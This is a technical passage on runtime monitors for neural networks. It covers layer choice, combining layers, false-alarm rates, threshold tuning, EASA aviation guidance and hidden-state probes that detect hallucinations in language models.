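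How much earlier layers help also depends on the network. A classifier trained on ten classes of small images can have a long tunnel, which gives earlier layers a clear advantage, while a network trained on ImageNet may have no tunnel. Within a single network, the best layer depends on the type of strange input. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compared the layers of a ViT, using small networks that rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features. The final layer was best for NINCO, a set of novel classes, and for ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renderings of familiar classes. Earlier layers were better for textures and for ImageNet-C, whose images contain artificial noise, blur or fog. Adding intermediate layers to the final one helped on all the datasets.

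This fits the results of Gul and colleagues. House numbers and textures differ from ordinary photographs in their edges, colours and repeated patterns, which early layers represent well. A novel animal photographed in the usual way differs mainly in what it is, which becomes clear only in later layers. *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern for transfer in vision transformers. Deeper layers did worse mainly because the new data differed from the original training data. Reading inside the feedforward part of a layer worked best when this difference was large, and reading the output of the attention part worked best when it was small.

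The rule has exceptions, since averaging CLIP's layers also helped on two sets of novel classes that resemble familiar ones, raising the average AUROC from 0.681 to 0.757. Engineers who know which changes to expect, such as fog or a dirty lens, can test layers on images of that kind. They cannot run such tests for objects nobody has thought of, which is a reason to monitor more than one layer.

### Combining layers

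The simplest combination runs a separate monitor on each layer and accepts a decision only if all of them accept it, as in the 2019 box experiments. It detects every strange input that any of the monitors detects, but it also collects all their false alarms. If three monitors each have a false alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate is 5% if they all reject the same inputs, 15% if they never do, and

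1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

if their false alarms are independent. To guarantee a combined rate of at most 5%, engineers would have to set each monitor to about 1.7%, which lowers its detection rate. This method needs a separate record and threshold for every layer.

Averaging the scores needs only one threshold, so engineers can set the false alarm rate directly, as with a single monitor. The risk is that a weak layer dilutes a strong one. Suppose that the average scores of familiar and strange inputs differ by δ₁ in one layer and δ₂ in another, and that all the scores vary around these averages with the same standard deviation σ. If the variation in the two layers is independent, averaging the scores gives a separation, in standard deviations, of

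(δ₁ + δ₂) / (√2 σ)

This is larger than δ₁/σ, the separation in the first layer alone, only if δ₂ is more than about 41% (√2 − 1) of δ₁. With normally distributed scores and δ₁ = 2σ, the first layer alone has an AUROC of 0.92. Averaging it with an equally good layer raises this to 0.98, and averaging it with a useless one lowers it to 0.84. If the scores of the two layers rise and fall together, the second layer has to be better than the first to help. These figures help explain why a few layers helped the smaller CLIP models while long combinations harmed ViT-L/14.

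Averaging usually adds little computation, because the network calculates the earlier activations anyway. For CLIP with ViT-B/16, reading all layers increased peak memory from 0.57 to 0.63 gigabytes and the average time per image by about 3%.

Joining the vectors of several layers into one lets a monitor detect unusual combinations, such as the early features of a scooter with the late features of a car, even when neither layer looks unusual by itself. But a long vector can take a lot of memory and computation. The pooled outputs of the four stages of ResNet-50 have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 entries, or 3,840 in total, so a covariance matrix for Mahalanobis distance grows from about 4.2 million entries for the last stage alone to 14.7 million for all four. Layers with large values can also dominate the others, which is why TRIM scales each layer's vector to length 1 before joining the vectors.

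In the 2024 lidar experiment, the joined monitor raised false alarms on 13.5% of the NuScenes scans that had no missed object, compared with 28.8% for the monitor of the final backbone layer, and it detected slightly more of the errors. On Kitti, its false alarm rate was 29.2%, lower than the final backbone layer's 37.3% but higher than the 22.4% for the processed laser points alone.

More input can make a joined monitor worse. When TRIM added the neck to the early and middle blocks, its AUROC fell from 0.704 to 0.692. An ideal monitor could ignore the neck, but TRIM had to learn what to ignore from 3,040 scans with errors. A much shorter joined vector reduces this problem. For example, the extreme values that Rajasekaran and colleagues use form a vector of only 98 numbers for the 49 activation layers of ResNet-50. On familiar images, each of these extremes clusters around a single peak,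 so a simple distance from the usual values is enough to score them.

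## Wrong decisions that look normal, and the cost of false alarms

Reading several layers helps a monitor detect strange inputs, but a network can also make a wrong decision on an input that looks ordinary. Suppose the invented car-and-truck network receives a truck, input E, and produces the activations (1.9, 0, 1.1, 0). The car logit is 1.5 × 1.9 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 3.4 and the truck logit is −0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5 × 1.1 = −0.4, so the network classifies the truck as a car with confidence 0.978.

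| Measure | Input E, a truck | The three recorded cars |
|---|---|---|
| On/off pattern | 1010 | 1010 |
| Neuron 1 | 1.9 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| Neuron 3 | 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.978 | 0.961 to 0.992 |
| Energy score | 3.42 | 3.04 to 4.01 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 0.33 | 0 to 1.4 |

The pattern monitor and the box monitor both accept E. Its other values also lie within the range of the recorded cars, and it is closer to the car mean than two of those cars are. A stricter threshold would not help, because any threshold that rejects E on one of these scores also rejects at least one recorded car. A monitor of an earlier layer might separate E from the cars, but only if the truck's values in that layer are unusual for a car.

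An error like this can happen when the network has learned a misleading cue. If most of the training cars were on city streets and most of the trucks were in depots, a neuron that responds partly to street scenery helps the network classify the training images. A truck on a city street may then produce activations typical of a car. The monitor's record comes from the same images, so it reflects the same cue.

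Wrong training labels have a similar effect. If people labelled some pickup trucks in the training images as cars, the network may learn to classify them as cars too. The first pattern and box monitors leave misclassified training images out of the record, but these trucks stay in it because the network's decision matches the wrong label and so counts as correct.

The classes may also overlap. The front view of a small van may not show whether it is a car or a truck, and then even the best possible classifier is sometimes wrong. If the invented network is well calibrated, about 22 of every 1,000 decisions with a confidence of 0.978 are errors. Where the classes overlap completely, nothing in the last hidden layer distinguishes those 22 errors from the 978 correct decisions.

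Attackers can also construct inputs that cause a wrong decision while the activations look normal, so monitoring the last hidden layer is not a reliable defence against them.

### Why detecting strange inputs is not enough

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a runtime monitor should detect errors and that detecting out-of-distribution inputs is a poor substitute. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs that it handles correctly:

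D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the right answer for input x. An ideal monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects all others. The set depends on the network, so a retrained network needs a different ideal monitor even if the training data stay the same. An ideal out-of-distribution detector depends only on the data, so it would be the same for a good network and a bad one.

It is also hard to say where the training distribution ends. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR10 test images in steps, and a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2% and 37.9%. Someone has to decide at which step the images become out-of-distribution. If they do so at the first step, a perfect out-of-distribution detector rejects all the images from that step, even though the network classifies about four in five of them correctly. It is much easier to establish whether a decision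 is right, at least in a test with labelled images.

To measure the difference, they counted how many of the network's errors a perfect out-of-distribution detector would catch. They simulated this detector using the known origin of each image. They tested two networks on three familiar datasets, each paired with nine sets of unfamiliar or altered images, for a total of 54 cases. In the 18 cases with novel classes, the perfect detector missed a median of more than 7% of the errors. It missed even more when the images were altered versions of familiar ones.

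The missed errors all come from ordinary images, so their share of all errors depends on how common novel images are. For example, a network that is 93% accurate on ordinary images would make 700 errors on 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 errors on 10,000 novel ones. The perfect detector would miss 700 of these 10,700 errors, or 6.5%. With only 100 novel images, the network would make 800 errors and the detector would still miss 700 of them, or 87.5%. Tests with equal numbers of ordinary and novel images therefore make out-of-distribution detection look much safer than it would be where novel objects are rare.

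The choice of label also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors of the last hidden layer or the logits across the 54 cases. The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out as clearly at catching out-of-distribution images. Clipping activations with ReAct also had a clearer benefit when they counted errors.

Some errors do look unusual. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and in a two-dimensional projection of the activations, many of these lay far from the compact clusters of correctly classified images. Leaving misclassified images out of the record makes the boxes tighter. Across the 54 cases, this raised the average share of errors that a simple box monitor caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of its rejections that were errors stayed at about 68%. The designers of the first pattern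 and box monitors had left these images out on intuition, and the small gain confirms their choice.

### Three monitors on a landing approach

In their runway experiment, Dario and colleagues test monitors as part of a larger system. A detector finds the runway in a camera image, and the aircraft can then compute its position from where the runway appears. The detector is YOLOv5-n, a small, fast network that they trained further on LARD, a dataset of landing images. They discarded 36% of the 12,212 training images because the aircraft was outside the permitted approach path. The remaining images show 27 runways, and the 2,212 test images show 79 others.

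The detector's 20.2% error rate on the uncorrupted test images reflects a strict standard. The overlap between the predicted and true boxes had to be at least 70% of the total area they cover together, whereas most tests require 50%. An image counted as an error if the detector missed even one runway or reported one that wasn't there.

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors:

- **The position monitor** checks the operating conditions. It rejects an image if the aircraft is outside the approach path, for example more than 3 nautical miles from the runway or rolled by more than 10 degrees. It relies on other sensors for these values.
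- **The image monitor** computes the brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and number of edges. It rejects an image if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images.
- **The logits monitor** draws boxes around the values that the network produced for correct detections.

The logits monitor reads the logits of a detector with a single class, "runway". This experiment therefore does not test the last hidden layer, which probably contains much more information about the image.

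Dario and colleagues report rejected errors and rejected correct answers as shares of all images. Dividing these by the shares of images that the detector got wrong (20.2%) and right (79.8%), respectively, gives the detection and false alarm rates below.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Share of rejections that were errors | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
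| None | – | – | – | 20.2% |
| Position | 23% | 20% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Image | 20% | 19% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Logits | 20% | 8% | 38% | 18.1% |
| Position and logits | 37% | 25% | 27% | 17.6% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% | 17.7% |

Errors occur in 20.2% of the images, so a monitor that rejected images at random would be right in 20.2% of its rejections. The position and image monitors barely improve on this. The logits monitor is right in 38% of its rejections, but it misses four in five errors. Together, the three monitors catch about half of the errors but reject 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught 41% of the errors.

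The last column matters most for anything that relies on the accepted answers. The logits monitor alone reduces the error rate from 20.2% to 18.1%. Adding the other two monitors nearly quadruples the number of rejections but lowers the error rate only to 17.7%.

The three monitors together caught 48% of the errors, close to the 51% expected if each caught its share independently of the others. Dario and colleagues take the nearly additive gains as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but unrelated monitors would produce much the same gains.

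The corrupted images separate "unusual" from "wrong" even more clearly. These are the results at the heaviest level of each corruption:

| Corruption | Images the detector got wrong | Image monitor: errors caught | Image monitor: correct answers rejected | Logits monitor: errors caught | Logits monitor: correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 60.5% | 100% | 100% | 34% | 25% |
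| Defocus blur | 61.6% | 100% | 100% | 21% | 40% |
| Fog | 29.3% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 40.7% | 70% | 73% | 20% | 18% |
| Random noise | 81.6% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

For every corruption, the image monitor rejects about the same share of wrong and correct answers. It detects the corruption but not whether the detector still answered correctly. Under heavy noise, it catches every error by rejecting every image, which is reasonable when 82% of the answers are wrong. In heavy fog, however, most of the answers it rejects are correct. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for such images because they are rare.

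Under heavy noise, the logits monitor is worse than no monitor. It rejects 46% of the correct answers and 6% of the wrong ones, so accepted answers are wrong 89% of the time and rejected answers 36% of the time. This is probably because the monitor checks the values for each detected runway. If noise hides the runway completely, the detector outputs nothing for the monitor to check, so the miss is not rejected. When the detector does find the runway, the noise may still make the values unusual enough for a rejection.

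Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

### How many warnings are right

The share of warnings that concern real errors depends on the monitor and on how often the network is wrong. If d is the detection rate, f the false alarm rate and e the network's error rate, then

share of warnings that are right = d·e / (d·e + f·(1 − e))

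For the logits monitor on uncorrupted images, the share of rejected decisions that are wrong is 0.198 × 0.202 / (0.198 × 0.202 + 0.083 × 0.798) = 0.38. The table applies the same formula to a better monitor that catches 70% of errors and rejects 5% of correct decisions.

| Network's error rate | Share of warnings that are right | Error rate among accepted decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78% | 7.3% |
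| 5% | 42% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 12% | 0.32% |
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.03% |

The monitor is equally good in every row and always reduces the error rate to about a third or less. But as the network improves, there are fewer errors to find, while the number of false alarms hardly changes. At an error rate of 0.1%, about 70 of every 71 warnings are false, and a person who has to respond to each one may soon stop taking them seriously.

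The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that a warning is right are

(d/f) × e/(1 − e)

so a monitor multiplies the odds of an error by d/f, which is 14 in this example. For half of the warnings to be right at an error rate of 0.1%, d/f would have to be 999. With a detection rate of 70%, that means a false alarm rate of 0.07%.

This also explains why the same monitor can look good in a test and bad in use. A test set that is half novel images has an error rate above 50%, so most warnings are correct even if the monitor is mediocre. AUROC doesn't show this difference because it doesn't depend on how common errors are.

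### Choosing a threshold

Most monitors produce a score, and engineers have to choose the threshold for rejecting a decision. They often choose the one that accepts 95% of ordinary or correctly classified images. This fixes the false alarm rate at 5% on such images, but engineers set it without considering how many errors the monitor catches.

Other methods use a set of labelled images that includes some of the network's errors, and pick the threshold with the best value of a summary measure. Two common measures are

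F1 = 2 × P × d / (P + d)

g-mean = √(d × (1 − f))

where P is the share of warnings that are right. F1 depends on the proportion of errors in the tuning set because P does. The g-mean does not.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tested such methods with 24 monitors, each on nine kinds of unfamiliar or altered images. In 116 of 864 trials, tuning for F1 produced a threshold that rejected every image. This can happen when errors are common in the tuning set. Suppose that the network is wrong on 60% of the images, and that the best threshold that doesn't reject everything catches 60% of these errors while rejecting 20% of the correct decisions. Its F1 is 0.69. Rejecting everything has P = 0.6 and d = 1, which gives a higher F1 of 0.75. Tuning for the g-mean avoids this problem, because rejecting everything makes 1 − f zero and therefore the g-mean zero.

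Dang and colleagues reduced the problem by repeating images from the smaller group until errors and correct decisions were roughly balanced. After this balancing, a threshold tuned for F1 caught more errors than one tuned for the g-mean, but it also caused more false alarms. The usual 95% threshold caused fewer false alarms than the one tuned for the g-mean, but it caught fewer errors and gave a worse balance between caught errors and false alarms.

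The main question was whether a threshold still works on a kind of image that nobody anticipated. Thresholds worked best when they were tuned on ordinary images and examples of the same kind of problem that the monitor later faced. Without those examples, performance was worse, even when the tuning set included the eight other kinds of problem image. The best remaining option was to tune for the g-mean on ordinary images alone. The other kinds were too varied to make up for the missing examples. Some contained many strange-looking images that the network still classified correctly, and others contained errors on images that looked almost unchanged.

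Many published results come from monitors whose settings were chosen using images like those in the test. According to Dang and colleagues, these results may not reflect how well the monitors would detect unforeseen problems, which are the main reason to have a monitor.

The g-mean also weights d and 1 − f equally, which may not suit a network that is rarely wrong. A threshold with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20% has a g-mean of 0.80. One with rates of 60% and 1% has a slightly lower g-mean, 0.77. If the network is wrong once in 100 decisions, only 4% of the warnings are right at the first threshold, compared with 38% at the second.

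A more direct approach is to compare costs. If accepting an error costs c_e, rejecting a correct decision costs c_f, and the probability that the decision is wrong is p, then rejection has the lower expected cost when

p > c_f / (c_f + c_e)

If an accepted error does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the monitor should reject every decision with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. In the invented network, if its confidence is well calibrated, this rule rejects both the truck E, with a 2.2% chance of error, and the ordinary car A, with a 1.8% chance. The rule requires a reliable probability of error, and most monitoring scores do not provide one. Engineers can estimate it from labelled images, but the estimate holds only while errors remain about as common as they were in those images.

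### What to do after a warning

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. If a landing system ignores a rejected image and waits for the next, a false alarm causes a delay of a fraction of a second. If it abandons the landing, a false alarm wastes fuel and time and adds to the crew's workload. A system can therefore set its threshold to raise alarms more readily for mild responses than for drastic ones.

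It can also wait for several rejections in a row before it reacts. Suppose a monitor has a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and its outputs for successive images are independent. Requiring three rejections in a row reduces the false alarm rate to 0.05³ = 0.0125%, but also the detection rate to 0.7³ ≈ 34%. Successive images are usually very similar, so in practice neither rate would fall that far, and a false alarm caused by an unusual building may last as long as the building is in view.

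Waiting also lengthens the time between an error and the system's response. Cheng and colleagues treat this reaction time as a separate safety requirement, because if the monitor detects a missed object too late, even full braking may not prevent a collision.

Position and image monitors do not need the network's output, so a system can run them first and skip the network if they reject the image. Dario and colleagues arrange their three monitors this way. A monitor of the last hidden layer can run only after the network has processed the image.

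An engineer also can't tell from a warning from that layer, such as "neuron 4 is outside its range", whether the cause is fog, a dirty lens or an unknown vehicle, so the warning gives little guidance on what to do. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, address this with a monitor that learns which operating conditions, such as weather, type of scene, time of day and image contrast, tend to accompany errors, without using the network's internal values. The monitor groups similar conditions, represents each group by a typical example (such as a clear day on a city street) and learns a readable rule for predicting errors in that group.

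Engineers can then calculate the share of errors in each group and restrict the system to conditions where this share is acceptable. Salvi and colleagues report that, on their driving data, the monitor improved safety more than existing monitors did while keeping the system available. But the monitor can only use measured conditions. If the network classifies the truck E as a car on a clear day, when it is usually reliable, nothing in those conditions would lead the monitor to reject the decision.

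### What aviation guidance asks for

The runway detector is meant for aviation, which has a strict approval process. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing the rules for machine learning in aircraft, and most are not yet final. Its March 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance, but companies can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist.

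EASA proposed a new issue in June 2026, with comments due by August 12. According to EASA (2026), it extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. In such operations, there may be no pilot on board to take over when a monitor flags a doubtful decision. In a separate proposal from November 2025, EASA set out detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act.

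EASA's overview for aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) lists questions they should put to applicants, including how the applicant will detect and manage falling performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. Authorities should also ask how the system handles alerts and lets people override it, and whether the role it gives them is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, since people may trust a system's output too much or too little. A monitor whose warnings are nearly all false would make it harder for people to judge how much to trust the system.

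The overview calls for evidence in proportion to the risk and a clear link between that evidence and the safety assessment. It does not require a particular kind of monitor or set a minimum detection rate or a maximum false alarm rate, so applicants have to work out much of the detail themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into requirements for its machine-learning part.

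EASA also suggests asking whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. Evidence from normal conditions alone would have been misleading for the logits monitor in the runway experiment. When this monitor issued a rejection, an error was almost twice as likely as usual on uncorrupted images, but less than half as likely as usual under heavy noise.

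## Language models: what the final hidden state shows and where error signals are strongest

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, also compute their output from a last hidden layer. A model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces an activation vector, called a hidden state, for each token. To continue the text, the model multiplies the newest token's final hidden state by the output weights, which gives one logit for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

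The classes of a language model are tokens. Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with about 7 billion parameters, selects each token from about 152,000 options using the 3,584 numbers in its final hidden state. An answer takes many such choices, none of which is between "true" and "false". Researchers call a fluent but false answer a hallucination, and in much of their work on hidden states they try to detect these answers.

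### Next-token entropy

The simplest measure of a model's uncertainty is how widely it spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy expresses this as one number:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over all tokens v. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and two others have 0.05 each, H is 0.39. If four tokens have 0.25 each, H is 1.39.

A false statement can have low entropy. Suppose a model writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, using the two tokens "Syd" and "ney". It may have given "Can", for Canberra, nearly the same probability as "Syd". But once "Syd" is in the text, "ney" is almost certain, which lowers the average entropy of the answer. A true statement can also have high entropy, because a model may divide its probability between two phrasings of the same answer, such as "Canberra" and "It is Canberra".

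In *HaluNet*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked Llama3-8B's answers to trivia questions by entropy, which separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.711. HaluNet, a small trained network that also uses the hidden states, reached 0.922. Entropy can do much worse on long texts. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) used entropy to find false names, dates and citations in long answers and got an AUROC of 0.51, close to guessing.

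### Neurons that adjust confidence

Some neurons near the output change a model's confidence with little effect on the ranking of the tokens. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied these "entropy neurons" in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The neurons act through a normalization step just before the output weights. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, give a common form of this step:

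z = D x / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

Here x is the vector that leaves the final layer, D rescales each entry by a learned constant, and z is the vector that the output weights multiply. If a neuron adds a large component to x in a direction that the output weights ignore, RMS(x) rises and all the logits shrink by the same factor, which has the same effect as raising the temperature.

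The invented car-and-truck network illustrates this if we add such a step, without D. For the ordinary car, (2, 0, 1, 0), the RMS is 1.118. Dividing by it reduces the gap between the logits from 4 to 3.58, which gives a confidence of 0.973. The direction (0.5, 0.5, −1, 0) affects neither logit. Adding three times this direction gives (3.5, 1.5, −2, 0), with an RMS of 2.151. The gap falls to 1.86 and the confidence to 0.865, but the decision is still "car".

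A language model has many more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its final hidden state, so there may be no direction that leaves every logit exactly unchanged, but some directions come close. These directions complicate the use of monitors such as ViM, which treat a large component in an unusual direction as a sign of a strange input. In a language model, such a component may be part of how the model normally lowers its confidence.

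### Reading earlier layers through the output weights

Researchers can also take the vector x from an earlier layer, apply the model's final normalization and multiply the result by the output weights, a technique called the logit lens. This shows which tokens the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. The technique works to some extent because each layer adds its result to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, so an earlier vector can already resemble the final one.

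Liu and colleagues used the logit lens to measure confidence at several layers. Their score is

g(z) = (w_c · z)² / ‖z‖²

where w_c is the weight vector of the token with the highest logit at that layer. It is a squared version of Liu and Qin's proximity score for image classifiers, without the subtraction of the global mean. The table shows how well the score separated right from wrong answers in the final three layers of three models, with the final layer first.

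| Questions | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.749, 0.692, 0.653 | 0.754, 0.753, 0.659 | 0.712, 0.743, 0.628 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.608, 0.565, 0.553 | 0.628, 0.589, 0.576 | 0.691, 0.687, 0.655 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 0.523, 0.508, 0.516 | 0.613, 0.552, 0.571 | 0.746, 0.737, 0.677 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.503, 0.529, 0.538 | 0.765, 0.696, 0.623 | 0.756, 0.779, 0.629 |

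The final layer had the highest AUROC in nine of the 12 cases. Some of the differences are small, and two of the test sets have only 229 and 254 questions. The comparison also favours the final layer, because training fitted the output weights to that layer's vectors and not to earlier ones. The test of CLIP's intermediate layers had the same mismatch.

### Training a probe for wrong answers

A probe avoids this mismatch because it learns its own weights for the layer it reads. Researchers first collect questions with known answers and let the language model answer them. They then label each answer as right or wrong, usually with the help of another language model, and store the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. The simplest probe computes

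p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the stored hidden state, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The language model itself does not change. Many probes replace the linear formula with a small neural network.

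Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, trained such probes on 9,000 questions from each of five question-answering datasets, validated them on another 1,000 and tested them on 7,405 to 10,000 more. The probes learn from errors as well as correct answers, whereas the pattern and box monitors record only correct decisions. They are therefore trained to detect failures directly and do not depend on wrong answers producing unusual hidden states.

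The detector can tolerate some errors in its training labels. Tong and colleagues had the answering model judge its own answers against the reference answers, and these labels agreed with the majority vote of three human annotators in 94% of 284 cases. In one test, deliberately reversing 20% of the training labels lowered the AUROC by only 0.008, and reversing 30% lowered it by 0.036.

A bigger problem is that a probe may learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. If the model often fails on questions about dates, a probe can do well by recognizing those questions, without detecting uncertainty about the particular answer. Testing the probe on a different dataset might expose this shortcut, but new questions from the same dataset would not.

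The results of such tests vary widely. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, trained linear probes for Gemma3 12B on two of three datasets and tested them on the third. The AUROC was 0.549 on trivia, 0.512 on medical multiple-choice questions and 0.568 on school mathematics. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, reported higher AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B, mostly between 0.72 and 0.88 for probes given only the question. Three of their four datasets contained short factual questions, so the training and test data differed less.

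### Which token to read

An answer has a hidden state for every token, and the choice of token can matter more than the choice of layer. The last token's hidden state can draw on the entire answer, but that token may come after the model has already answered the question. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the location of a radio station in Missouri and repeated the same sentence until it reached the length limit. In another answer, it changed its "no" to "yes" partway through.

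To fix this, they cut the answer after its first sentence and read the last token of what remains. With the layer chosen by their own rule, this raised the average AUROC over the five datasets from 0.725 to 0.875 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.853 to 0.869 for Mistral-7B, which usually stops after one sentence anyway. Most of the original difference between the models therefore came from where their answers ended, not from errors being easier to detect in Mistral's hidden states.

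A probe can also read the question before the model has written anything. These are the AUROC values that Bhatnagar and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Dataset | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.873 | 0.940 |
| NQ-Open | 0.833 | 0.884 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.822 | 0.871 |
| WebQuestions | 0.840 | 0.877 |

Most of the signal is thus available before the first token of the answer. A system could use it to send a difficult question to a stronger model immediately, and the probe adds less than 0.1% to the computation for a single token. A probe that uses only the question predicts whether the model is likely to fail, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

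### Where probes find errors most easily

In several comparisons from 2025 and 2026, probes trained on right and wrong answers performed better on an earlier layer than on the last. Wang and colleagues tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on question answering. The best layer was consistently an intermediate one, though its position varied between models and datasets.

They wanted to find a good layer without training a probe on each. Their rule uses intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the hidden states vary. For each hidden state, they divide the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. If this ratio is μ and the intrinsic dimension is d, then in theory

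average of ln μ = 1/d

so an average of 0.05 means about 20 dimensions. The intrinsic dimension typically reaches one peak in the middle of the model and a second, often higher, near the output. The rule selects the first peak that is not followed by a continued rise over the next few layers.

On three of the datasets, HotpotQA, TriviaQA and PsiLoQA, selecting the highest peak instead of the first often leads to a very late layer. For Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, AUROC on these datasets was 0.04 to 0.10 lower with the highest peak. This gives a rough idea of how much detection worsens when the chosen layer is too late, although the highest peak was not always in the final layer.

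Tong and colleagues divided the layers of two models into thirds and averaged the AUROC within each third:

| Model and third of its layers | SQuAD | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, early | 0.836 | 0.783 | 0.723 |
| Llama3-8B, middle | 0.855 | 0.812 | 0.721 |
| Llama3-8B, late | 0.814 | 0.798 | 0.683 |
| Qwen3-14B, early | 0.847 | 0.879 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3-14B, middle | 0.887 | 0.922 | 0.799 |
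| Qwen3-14B, late | 0.856 | 0.883 | 0.758 |

The middle third of the layers was best in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. Its overall average was 0.833, compared with 0.805 for the early third and 0.799 for the late third. Surprisingly, the early third did as well as the late one. Perhaps the early layers already encode the type of question, which helps to predict errors. HaluNet also uses token probabilities and entropy, which do not depend on the layer and may narrow the differences between the thirds.

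Two other comparisons give the position of the best layer. For Mrykhin and Malykh, the table shows the median over three datasets for probes that read the completed answer.

| Comparison | Model | Number of layers | Best layer | Layers before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | 32 | about 14 | 18 |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | about 20 | 8 |
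| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 35 | about 28 | 7 |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 19 | 9 |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | Qwen3-8B | 36 | 25 | 11 |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | Qwen3-32B | 64 | 57 | 7 |

For probes that read only the question, Mrykhin and Malykh found the strongest error signals at medians of 9, 11 and 11 layers before the end. They suggest counting layers from the end because this distance varied less between models than relative depth did. The distance still depended on the task. For probes that read completed answers, the median was 15 layers before the end for trivia and 3 for medical questions.

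The exact peaks may be unreliable. On WebQuestions, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 0.877 and then declined only gradually, while the curve for Gemma-3-4B fluctuated from layer to layer. Wang and colleagues also trained linear probes on neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B. On PsiLoQA, the score was 0.885 at the layer their rule had selected, 0.792 at the next layer and 0.856 at the one after. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so part of this variation probably comes from the training of the probes. Even if all layers were equally good, the best of 32 noisy results would look better than the final layer's. Random variation can't easily explain why earlier layers score higher across so many models and datasets, but it can exaggerate their advantage.

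### Predicting disagreement instead of errors

In *KA2L*, Yin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend, with probes generally performing better at deeper layers. They trained probes on nine models of up to 9 billion parameters, using three datasets. The best layer was one of the last three in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset.

These probes had a different task. Yin and colleagues asked each model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and grouped answers with the same meaning. They then computed the semantic entropy:

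SE = −Σₖ (n_k/N) ln(n_k/N)

where n_k is the number of answers in group k and N is the total number. When they asked one model ten times where the ice cream brand Häagen-Dazs came from, it answered Poland four times, the United States twice, Scandinavia twice, and Belgium and Jamaica once each. The semantic entropy is 1.47. The probe had to predict from the question alone whether this number would be above a threshold.

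A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a semantic entropy of zero, so a probe trained on semantic entropy learns to treat the question as "known". A probe trained on right and wrong answers would learn to flag it. The final hidden state at the end of the question determines the probabilities of the first answer token, so it makes sense that a probe can predict disagreement between answers well from that state. The logit-lens results of Liu and colleagues fit this explanation, since their score also measures how clearly the model favours one token.

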